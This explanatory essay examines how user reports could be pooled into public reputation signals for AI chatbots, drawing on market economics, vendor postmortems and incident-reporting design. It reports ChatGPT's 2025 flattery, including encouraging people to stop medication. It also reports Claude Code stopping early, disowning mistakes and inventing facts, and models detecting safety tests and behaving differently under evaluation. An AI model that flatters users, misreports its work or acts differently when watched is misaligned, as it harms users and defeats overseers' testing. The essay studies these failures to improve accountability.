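# Building public reputation signals for AI systems from private user experience

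## Why experience with AI systems stays private and what is lost

A reputation system collects many people's experiences of a product or seller and publishes a summary for people who have none. Such systems have covered online sellers since the 1990s, and hotels and drivers soon followed. Little like this exists for AI systems such as chatbots, although every day millions of people learn on their own how these systems behave.

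Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether a pain in her calf after a long flight can wait until Monday. It tells her to rest and stretch, and on Sunday a doctor finds a blood clot. She cannot find out from her own account whether she had bad luck or whether the chatbot regularly gets questions like hers wrong.

A single user can rarely tell whether a chatbot's mistake is part of a pattern. Suppose a chatbot gets a certain kind of question dangerously wrong one time in fifty, at random, and a thousand people each ask it ten such questions. About 817 of them will never see a bad answer, 167 will see exactly one, and only 16 will see more than one. Together, though, they will have about 200 bad answers out of 10,000, which is enough to estimate the error rate if they notice the errors and report them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes a system for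 collecting such reports. People who believe an AI system has harmed them file reports, and when many similar reports accumulate, somebody has reason to look for an underlying fault.

Reputation is what people expect of a party they have not dealt with, based on how it has treated others. A reputation signal is a public summary of many experiences with an AI system that lets other people predict how the system will behave. The signal rates the whole system, meaning a model together with the product, settings and instructions through which people use it. One model can behave quite differently in two products. The vendor develops or sells the system, and the user is the person typing. A report is one person's account of one experience with a named system. The operator runs the reputation system and collects the reports, and may be the vendor, a customer or an outsider.

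### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a chair, before paying, but can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only by using it. They may never be able to judge a credence good. For example, a patient who recovers from an operation may still not know whether she needed it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes credence goods markets as markets for expert services, where the seller knows more than the customer and can exploit that advantage. People do poorly in laboratory versions of these markets, though some concern for one another sustains a moderate amount of honest trade.

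Anyone can compare chatbots' prices beforehand, and a week's use shows whether the letters a chatbot writes sound right. But users mostly have to take the accuracy of its medical or legal advice on trust. Checking that advice can take a panel of physicians, which someone asking about a sore calf does not have. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial, had 1,298 British adults decide what to do about invented medical scenarios, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, some with the help of a chatbot and some without. Scoring their decisions required three physicians to settle the right course of action in each scenario, and four more, who had not seen the scenarios before, to list the conditions a sensible person should consider.

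*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows that trade can collapse when buyers cannot tell good products from bad. In its example, used cars are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all must sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which makes them worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, so nobody buys. Lowering the price does not help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average at most three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars are sold. If everyone could see quality and buyers had enough money, every car would be sold, and the average gain of 0.5 per car would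 not be lost.

The market for AI has not collapsed in this way. People can try most chatbots for little or nothing and judge much of what they care about by using them. The mechanism probably harms the qualities they cannot see. Akerlof pointed out that when buyers judge sellers by the average quality of a group, the reward for one seller's good quality goes mainly to the group, so each seller has an incentive to skimp. A vendor that pays doctors to check its medical answers faces this incentive if the public credits chatbots in general with the improvement. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) tests AI systems in an experimental market modeled on Akerlof's. Some of its low-quality systems match the good ones on accuracy in outside benchmarks but fall short elsewhere, so a benchmark score alone would not identify them.

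Akerlof also listed the institutions that keep real markets from unravelling: guarantees, brand names, chains and licensing. General-purpose chatbots rarely come with a guarantee on their answers, and they don't need a licence the way doctors do. That leaves brand names, which work because a disappointed customer can retaliate by buying less, but she first has to know that she has cause to be disappointed.

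### How reputation disciplines a seller

Tadelis's *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* gives an example of why an opportunistic seller might behave well. A buyer values an item at $25 and pays $15 in advance, and the seller spends $5 on shipping. An honest seller ships the item. An opportunistic seller keeps the money and ships nothing whenever that is more profitable, as it is when there is only one sale. In that case, the buyer stands to gain $10 or lose $15, and should buy only if the chance that the seller is honest is at least 60%.

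If there is a second sale a month later and the buyer remembers the first, cheating at once brings the opportunist $15 and ends the relationship. Shipping brings $10 now and the chance to cheat for $15 next month. So the opportunist ships as long as a dollar next month is worth at least a third of a dollar today. The buyer can also take more risk. Even if she assumes that opportunists always cheat, a patient buyer should make the first purchase when the chance that the seller is honest is as low as three in seven, because a good first sale identifies a seller worth returning to. More months of sales lower that threshold further.

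Reputation can work even if the same buyer never comes back, but later buyers must learn what happened to earlier ones. That step is missing for AI systems. When a user quits in disgust, the vendor loses one subscription, and the next user learns nothing from the experience.

Tadelis, who once worked at eBay, reviews evidence from the site on whether reputation works in practice. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8%. This is only a correlation, and well-rated sellers may also write better listings, so another team sold identical collectors' postcards under an established account and under new ones, assigning the cards at random. The established account fetched about 8% more. Both results show how buyers respond. The best evidence that sellers respond too comes from 2008, when eBay stopped them from giving customers negative ratings in retaliation.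 Customer satisfaction rose and sellers did not leave any faster, which suggests that the same sellers were trying harder.

In a less encouraging study, two economists bought baseball cards on eBay and had professional graders examine them. Sellers with good ratings were less likely to default or send counterfeits, but among the genuine cards, higher ratings did not go with higher quality. The ratings reflected cheating that buyers could detect, but not differences in quality that only an expert could see. The quality of a chatbot's medical advice is also largely something only an expert can judge.

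### Why a chatbot is harder to rate than a hotel

A hotel stays in one place, two guests in the same week have much the same stay, and either can complain about a cold shower without embarrassment. To make her complaint credible, the woman with the blood clot would have to publish her symptoms, and perhaps the rest of a conversation she thought was private. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which draws on what people write about AI on social media, includes a comment from someone whom a company had asked for screenshots showing that its models held their personal information. The commenter asked why they had to give up their privacy before they could opt out. Another commenter was torn about an assistant that looked useful, and considered opening it only in a private browser window because everything they uploaded would be tied to their email account. These anecdotes don't show how common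 the worry is, but they do show that asking for proof can itself put people off.

If a user publishes a bad answer she received, a second user may ask the same question and get a good one. Language models usually produce text by drawing each next word at random from the likely ones, so identical questions can lead to different advice. Products that remember past conversations add to this variation. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that a personalised system has a family of behaviours that shifts with the user's history, rather than a single stable behaviour. Older systems, such as search ranking, were easier to audit because an auditor could repeat an input and expect the same output. Cha's position paper does not measure how large the differences are, but even if they are modest, two users can truthfully give contradictory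 ratings.

Vendors also change their systems while people are using them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after releasing it. A rating averaged over that spring would combine reviews of at least two versions, and the reviewers might not have known.

Chatbots are also used for more varied tasks than hotels are. People bring them contract clauses, broken code, homework and grief, and a system that is excellent with code may be poor with grief, so an average rating is little help to anyone with a particular task. Cha adds that the same answer may hurt one person and not another because they read it differently, even if they have the same task and background.

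The hardest cases are those in which the user is content. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) classified real conversations by their potential to disempower the user, for instance by reinforcing a distorted belief or taking over a decision that was the user's to make. In every category examined, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The classification marks potential for harm, not proven harm, and the ratings record first impressions that some users may have revised later. Still, a reputation signal based only on satisfaction would rank a system higher for having such conversations.

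### Why testing before release does not fill the gap

Vendors and governments test AI systems before release, sometimes for dangers that no user should have to discover. But testers have to guess what people will ask and how long their conversations will be. A newer difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation.

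*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's own audits. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's graders judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the behaviour or in which direction. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also detect tests.

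*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared six models' decisions in safety tests, where the model meets a warning or restriction in the middle of a long task, with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, although a model that recognizes a test might be expected to behave better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for raised its scores considerably if the stated purpose was right and lowered them considerably if it was wrong. A test can therefore make a system look better or worse than it is, and finding out which requires looking at what the system does for the people who use it.

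### What a useful signal needs

The woman with the sore calf would have wanted to know, before she asked, how often this chatbot gets medical questions badly wrong. An informative signal would give her something close to that. It has to distinguish between systems that differ, which ratings can't do when they drift up towards five stars, and it has to cover a particular kind of task. Where users can't judge the answers, it also needs somebody who can, because pooling ratings from thousands of people who didn't notice an error only gives a precise measure of how satisfied they were.

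A public reputation signal has to be hard to fake, because vendors gain by praising themselves and disparaging rivals. It also has to keep conversations private, or the people with the most serious experiences will stay silent. These requirements conflict, because the simplest proof that a report is genuine is a name and a full transcript, which those people would least like to share.

Lastly, the signal should be current and name the version of the system it describes, so that people don't judge a system by a version the vendor has since replaced. But an operator who counts only last month's reports about one version's answers to medical questions may have only a few dozen. The operator will then have to choose between publishing an imprecise figure for that version and a more precise one that combines several versions.

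## Cases in which scattered complaints proved right

Users have sometimes found faults in AI systems that the vendor's tests missed, even with no public reputation system to collect their reports. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 are easy to reconstruct because OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what went wrong. These cases are not a fair sample, because vendors never confirmed a fault in response to many other complaints, and nobody knows how many of those complaints were right.

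### ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference. Soon people were posting conversations in which ChatGPT praised or agreed with almost anything they typed. Many of the posts were jokes, but *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* describes others in which ChatGPT endorsed flat-earth beliefs or encouraged people to stop taking their medication.

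OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

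OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 and describes the tests before launch. Automated tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not name flattery as the problem, and no test before launch measured it. OpenAI relied on the favourable results despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

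Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. During this stage of training, a model writes many answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

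OpenAI also used thumbs ratings as one measure in its A/B tests. It had therefore trained the model partly to earn approval and then tested it partly by measuring approval, so the tests were unlikely to show that the training had gone too far. Public posts let someone who might have enjoyed one flattering answer see from twenty strangers' screenshots that ChatGPT was flattering other people too.

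It is unclear how much the posts sped up the reversal. *Aggregated Individual Reporting* credits them, while OpenAI mentions user feedback as one of several signals it was watching. The people who posted had found the fault, but they could not have known about the new reward signal, and only OpenAI could look for the cause.

### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

People often complain that chatbots are getting worse. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* describes a wave of such complaints about Claude in 2024. Anthropic investigated, found no widespread problem and said it had not changed the model. Users had made similar complaints about ChatGPT since 2023. They may complain because they have grown used to what once impressed them, or because answers vary at random and they happened to get several bad ones. So when people began reporting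 worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual complaints.

This time there were three faults, which Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes. On August 5, a routing error began sending ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic keeps for very long texts. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's models. Two more faults followed on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other sometimes excluded the most likely next word when Claude was choosing what to write.

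On August 29 Anthropic made a routine change to the way it spreads traffic across servers, which accidentally increased the misrouting. Complaints jumped that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the change, which looked harmless. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted while the fault lasted.

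Users' accounts contradicted one another, partly because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a message, later messages in that conversation were likely to go there too. If 1,000 people sent 100 requests each and 0.8% were misrouted at random, about 550 people would have at least one misrouted request. If those 800 requests came in runs of 20, at most 40 people would be affected, and each would have a very bad session while everyone else noticed nothing. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' cloud services had even less reason to complain, because the misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

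Anthropic's tests did not detect the problems users were describing, in part because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a test that scores the final result can miss it. Engineers also often could not look at the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs, because Anthropic's privacy rules limit their access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback.

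Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints had persisted and become more frequent. On September 2 it withdrew the change that caused the stray characters, and on September 4 it corrected the routing, thirty days after the routing error began. Anthropic had already found the disappearing-word bug in Haiku 3.5, a small model, when it noticed user reports about an older model, Opus 3, that fit the same bug. It reversed the change in Opus 3 on September 12.

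In the postmortem, Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Users could not have checked this, or worked out that a vague impression of decline had three separate causes. The useful reports described a specific change in behaviour or included an example.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The third case took longest to resolve and produced the most evidence from outside Anthropic. Claude Code reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands, often for many minutes without supervision. Before acting, the model can write out its reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking. An "effort" setting affects how much thinking it does.

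According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company made three harmful changes. One, on March 4, lowered the default effort from high to medium, because on high the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had made Claude only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7.

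On March 26 Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made it do so at every later turn. Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep the text between actions to 25 words or fewer. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing, but a wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and it removed the instruction on April 20.

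Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. The deletion bug got past code reviewers and automated tests. It occurred only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one by hiding it in most sessions. Anthropic called this a corner case, but the programmer Simon Willison had eleven such sessions open when he wrote about the postmortem in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), and he estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. A company's staff may not use a product the way its customers do, which is one reason to collect reports from many kinds of user.

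#### What the logs showed

On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on GitHub, the site where users report Claude Code's bugs. She wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that she also said every senior engineer on her team had noticed something similar. The complaint came with an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file. Claude wrote the analysis from the logs of an engineer named Ben Vanik, who also posted it under his account name in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

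| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each file edited | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Editing a file without reading it is likely to break something, so these figures show a real change for the worse in how Claude worked for Vanik. They are much better evidence than an impression because the program recorded each action at the time, and the number of files read does not depend on how annoyed the user was.

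Still, they come from one person, and his work changed during the same period. In February he ran one to three sessions at once, and by early March he ran five to ten or more, across more projects. The baseline is also unsteady and short, because Claude had deleted his January logs. Claude read 21.8 files for each one it edited in the first, partial week, but only 6.3 in the next, before the supposed decline began.

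Vanik wrote a small program to detect when Claude tried to stop early or disown a mistake. It caught 173 attempts in the 17 days after March 8 and none before. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because he added each phrase the program searched for after an incident, and the analysis describes the program as unnecessary in the good period. The earlier count of zero may only mean that he had not written the program yet.

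#### What caused the decline

The analysis attributed the problem to reduced thinking. Each block of reasoning in the logs has a signature, and the signature's length had a 0.97 correlation with the length of the reasoning where both were visible. From this, it estimated that the typical block had shrunk by 67% by late February. It also noted that Anthropic had begun hiding the reasoning in early March, and concluded that the company was rationing thinking according to load.

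Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed this on the forum Hacker News, posting as bcherny. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw and did not reduce thinking. The saved transcripts no longer contained the reasoning, he said, so Claude might have misread them when it wrote the analysis. He suggested that two other changes might be responsible. Since February 9 the newest model had decided for itself how long to think (adaptive thinking), and since early March the default effort had been medium. Users could adjust both.

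Vanik replied that he had already set effort to the maximum and turned adaptive thinking off. Another user wrote that Claude rushed to finish even on high effort, and Cherny asked for reports with identification numbers so that his team could look at the conversations. After reading five transcripts, Cherny found that every request had used high effort, so the lower default could not be the cause. Claude had not reasoned at all in the turns where it invented facts. Cherny now suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off, but a user who tried this still got poor results.

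This exchange advanced the diagnosis faster than weeks of general complaints had. Transcripts ruled out one explanation within hours, and then a user's trial cast doubt on the next. Neither Cherny's team nor the users could have done this alone, because the users could not see the server's records and the team did not know which conversations to read.

The April 23 postmortem confirmed that Claude Code had got worse and that reduced reasoning was part of the cause. It did not confirm that hiding the reasoning had done any harm, or that Anthropic was saving computing power to users' detriment, and Anthropic says it never degrades its models on purpose. The postmortem also does not explain much of the decline recorded in Vanik's logs. By the week of February 16, Claude was reading only 2.8 files for each one it edited, but the first change in the postmortem came on March 4. If Vanik had effort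 at the maximum throughout, that change should not have affected him. The third change came two weeks after the logs end. Adaptive thinking or the changes in Vanik's own work might explain the earlier decline, but the published evidence does not settle the question.

#### Bad evidence for a true complaint

Claims became less accurate as they spread. On April 7 a widely shared post said someone had measured how much "dumber" Claude had become and put the drop at 67%. That figure was the analysis's estimate of the drop in the length of Claude's reasoning, which is not a measure of intelligence. On April 12 a group called BridgeMind reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on the group's benchmark and declared the model "nerfed", or deliberately weakened. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from thirty. VentureBeat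 reports that on the six tasks in both runs, the score had slipped only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

So an outsider in mid-April had reason to doubt the whole story. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published a week before the postmortem, offered one theory that people had grown used to something that once seemed magical. That was a sensible guess in 2024, but in 2026 it was wrong, or at least incomplete. Refuting the benchmark claim did not refute the complaint, which had never depended on it.

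Anthropic published its full explanation fifty days after the first harmful change. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that before then the company had first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later that some changes were for users' benefit. Some customers cancelled. In the postmortem, Anthropic thanked the people who had used its feedback command or posted reproducible examples, and said they had made the fixes possible.

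Users were good at noticing that a system had changed but not at identifying the cause, as expected when they can see its behaviour but not its code or settings. In 2025 three bugs looked to users like one general decline. In 2026 a single bug that deleted old reasoning also used up people's allowances faster, producing two complaints that seemed unrelated. An operator should therefore ask reporters to describe what happened, with an example if possible, and treat their explanation of the cause as a lead to check.

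### Faults that spread and faults that do not

In the GPT-4o case, social media accidentally did some of what a reputation system would do. One person posted a ridiculous answer, others recognised it and posted their own, and the platforms showed the popular posts to more people until OpenAI and the press could not miss them. Within days the story was big enough that journalists were calling Willison to ask about it (Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

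*Aggregated Individual Reporting* explains why scattered complaints were so well suited to exposing flattery. The flattery seemed to affect everybody, whatever they used ChatGPT for, and anyone could produce a funny or alarming example. Some users deliberately sought out the worst answers. Many serious faults affect few people and would make a dull post. Getting the dose of an uncommon drug wrong may be more dangerous than calling a silly business plan brilliant, but users are much less likely to share it.

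The number of posts about a fault is therefore a poor measure of how common or harmful the fault is. It depends on how entertaining the examples are and who is posting. Claude Code's faults were not funny and did not affect everyone, and they became a public controversy partly because a senior director at a large chip company wrote a long complaint full of numbers. Most users do not have her position or months of saved logs.

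Flattery also took a less obvious form. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a flood of puzzling emails in March 2025, a month before the update. The senders described incredible conversations with a ChatGPT that understood them as no person ever had. The Decoder's summary of the investigation describes the emails as a warning that sounded like praise. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. Because these are only the cases the reporters could find, they don't show how common such crises are, and they don't prove that ChatGPT caused each one.

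OpenAI reversed the April update within days, but this problem took months to become widely known, first through newspaper reporting and then in court. The first wrongful death suit that PolitiFact describes was filed in August 2025, and seven more suits, with claims including wrongful death and negligence, followed in November. According to a Times passage quoted by Slashdot, OpenAI "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening." The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model, but A/B tests showed that users kept coming back, and the team was overruled.

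Someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a hidden truth to them will not report a malfunction. They may give it a thumbs-up, and they will use it more. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said in an earlier Times article, excerpted by Longreads, that a person slowly going insane looks to a company like "an additional monthly user." A relative might see what is happening but has no button for reporting it. The evidence may also be deeply private and spread over hundreds of messages, so a single screenshot would show little.

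Virality probably only partly explains the difference in speed. OpenAI could undo the April update by restoring the previous version, but there was no single update to withdraw for delusions that built up over weeks of conversation. Nobody was counting the early signs either, though some of them were public. *Aggregated Individual Reporting* describes an analysis by Dai and colleagues of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to increase substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and someone looking at the time could have seen this almost as it happened. But nobody could tell from the posts how many people were using ChatGPT in this way, because only OpenAI had the records of use.

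## Deciding what is rated, who may report and who runs the system

On social media, a fault becomes public if somebody happens to post an example that others share. Anyone who wants to collect such experiences deliberately has to decide what people will report on, who may report and who will read the reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, by Jessica Dai, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Benjamin Recht and Irene Chen, proposes that people report specific experiences with one system. The operator combines these reports over time into a description of how the system behaves, and acts when it shows a serious enough problem.

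The patterns that call for action depend on the system. Dai and her co-authors give four examples, of which the vaccine system and the hospital study are real and the other two are hypothetical.

| System | Operator | Who reports | Pattern that matters | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | US health agencies | Vaccinated patients | A side effect appears more often than its usual rate | Investigates and informs the public |
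| A bank's loan algorithm | A nonprofit | Loan applicants | The bank turns down financially healthy Black applicants more often | Gathers evidence for a discrimination case |
| An AI scribe that writes up medical appointments | A hospital system | Its clinicians | The scribe gets wrong the medicines that patients take on a schedule | Tells the vendor and gives clinicians guidelines |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Users | A new model flatters people dangerously | Restores the old model and reviews its own tests |

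### What is rated

Each report in this plan concerns one system, because nobody can act on a complaint about AI in general. A complaint about "Claude" can also be too vague. For example, the routing error of 2025 barely affected people who used Claude through Google's cloud. A rating system that recorded only the model's name would have averaged their reports with those of Anthropic's direct customers, making Anthropic's service look better than it was and Google's look worse.

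Most users don't know which version of a model they used, but they know which product they opened, when, and what they wanted from it. The operator can ask for those details and work out the version later from the vendor's release notes. This fails when a vendor changes something without announcing it, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Even in that case, dated reports would have shown complaints rising in the last week of April, and the operator could have asked OpenAI what had changed.

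Rating each version and use of an AI system separately can leave few reports behind each rating. Suppose 2,400 people a year report on a chatbot, its vendor releases four versions in that time, and the operator distinguishes six kinds of use. Each combination of version and use gets 100 reports on average, and an unusual one may get five. The operator should publish combined figures where the numbers are small, but still record the product, date and use for every report, because it can't separate the reports later without those details.

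### Who may report and what they send

Someone affected by an AI system sometimes has reason to complain when its user does not. The AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed such a case in September 2026. An Australian patient agreed to let an AI scribe transcribe her first appointment with a urologist, and the scribe falsely wrote that she used psychedelic mushrooms. Only the doctor used the product, so a reporting system limited to account holders would have excluded the patient's complaint.

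Relatives can report problems that a deluded user would not. In one of the sample reports in *Aggregated Individual Reporting*, someone says a chatbot has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists companies, users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident as possible reporters.

Letting more people report creates problems. A relative who hasn't seen the conversation may misjudge what the chatbot contributed. The operator can also receive reports of one event from the user, her husband and her doctor, and mistake them for three events. Asking each reporter for their role and the date of the event lets the operator find most of these duplicates.

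The contents of a report limit what an operator can learn from it. Dai and colleagues devised a method for finding groups that a loan algorithm treats unfairly, using only demographic information about each person who complains. As reports arrive, a statistical test checks whether any group is complaining out of proportion to its size. The test limits the risk of a false alarm, but it can find only the kind of harm the operator set it up to find.

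In the hospital study, clinicians sent comments in their own words, and the researchers also had the scribe's text and the clinicians' corrections. The researchers grouped the comments by topic and found kinds of error that might endanger patients. They didn't have to name these errors in advance, but grouping comments gives no comparable guarantee against false alarms. An operator rating a general chatbot probably needs both a few multiple-choice questions, whose answers it can count, and a space where people can describe what happened.

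People are often unsure whether what they saw counts as harm, particularly if they do not know what others have experienced. Participants in an earlier study of user-led audits said this, according to Dai and her co-authors. So the operator should ask what happened and wait to judge whether it was harmful until it can compare many reports.

### Who runs it

A vendor can learn the most from a report because it knows when it shipped each update and can look up related records, as Anthropic did with the Claude Code transcripts. It can also repair the product. But it can define the subject narrowly, ignore what it finds or keep the results to itself. If a vendor publishes few complaints about its own product, outsiders cannot tell whether it received few or withheld some.

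A customer, such as a hospital that buys an AI scribe, sees how its own staff use the product. It cannot change the software, but it can tell clinicians when not to rely on it and press the vendor to fix problems. But its evidence comes from one workplace, and it may have no reason to publish.

An outsider, such as a charity or a government agency, usually knows little beyond what people report. It cannot fix problems itself, but it can bring pressure through the press or the courts. Charities also have trouble staying in operation. Dai and her co-authors note that foundations pay for many outside audits and that many of the auditors eventually disappear. UberCheats, a browser extension that journalists once praised, no longer exists. Staying in operation matters more for a reputation system than for a single study, because people need to compare this year's rating with last year's.

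An outsider is the most credible publisher of ratings, but the vendor is best placed to investigate complaints, so the two could divide the work. The outsider would collect the reports, publish the totals and, with the reporter's permission, send the vendor the conversation's ID. The vendor could then explain the fault or dispute the report, and the outsider would publish the vendor's response, but the vendor would not decide which complaints the public sees.

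### Which events somebody must report

All of this assumes that people choose to report. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), propose that the law should require some reports as well. They describe systems that a government agency runs, alone or with others. Whoever designs one has to settle six things:

- which events people must or may report;
- what information they give, and how;
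- who must report and who may;
- how soon they must do it;
- who receives the information and what they use it for;
- what penalties or protections apply.

Existing reporting systems have settled these points differently. Developers of self-driving cars in the US had to send crash data within one day, while the European Union gives companies 72 hours to report a leak of personal data. Pilots who report a safety problem to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, get some immunity from penalties such as losing their licence. Without that protection, a pilot who had made a dangerous mistake would have good reason not to report it.

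For AI, Gailmard and colleagues recommend mandatory reporting only for a narrow class of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures, and voluntary reporting for the rest. The main developers would have to report the severe events, and users could report whatever they liked. The US Food and Drug Administration already has a similar system for medical devices, which requires manufacturers to report and lets patients do so voluntarily. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a similar mixture and an agency to investigate incidents.

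Gailmard and colleagues reached this design after reviewing 21 studies of American reporting systems and comparing 11 of them. Broad reporting duties tend to produce too many trivial reports for an agency to handle, and companies may comply only superficially. Purely voluntary systems miss many events. The researchers would therefore start with a short list of mandatory events and lengthen it with experience, as California has done with its data breach law, which now covers biometric data.

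A short list covers only the dangers that somebody foresaw. In early 2025, few people would have listed flattery as a severe event, so it would have had to come to light through voluntary reports, which people often fail to send. Voluntary reports also matter more for a reputation signal, because severe events are too rare for the woman with the sore calf to learn from them how often a chatbot gets ordinary medical questions wrong.

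Gailmard and colleagues would also send AI incidents to existing agencies where possible, so that reports of a faulty AI medical device go to the Food and Drug Administration and reports of an aviation failure go to the aviation system. That suits products with one purpose, but a general chatbot may give both medical and legal advice. Sean McGregor, who directs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, told a US government workshop that AI has no administrative boundaries. In his slides, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), he counted about 23 organisations in incident reporting, 19 that share information about threats, 16 in threat intelligence and 7 that track incidents involving AI or algorithms.

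### What today's databases hold

The AI Incident Database is the closest thing to a public record of harm from AI. Anyone can submit a case, and human editors review it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for the editors. Did a specific event happen? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did the system help cause the event, so that the harm probably would not have happened without it? Did the event cause harm or come close to causing it? Does at least one adequate source support the account?

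These rules keep out most of what an ordinary user would want to complain about. Editors normally exclude degraded performance, ordinary inconvenience, and invented facts that never leave a private draft. The month in which Claude Code got worse would therefore not count without evidence of further harm. A chatbot that praises a silly business plan would not count either, unless somebody lost money on the plan.

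The case of the woman with the blood clot could qualify, but only if she made it public. Editors prefer court filings, official documents and independent reporting. They will use a first-hand social media post when it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it.

By September 2026 the database's numbering had reached incident 1697. McGregor counted 6,173 source documents in May, or about four for each incident. The entries that editors added from May to July 2026 show what sort of event gets in. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 148 of them by theme:

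| Theme | Entries |
|---|---|
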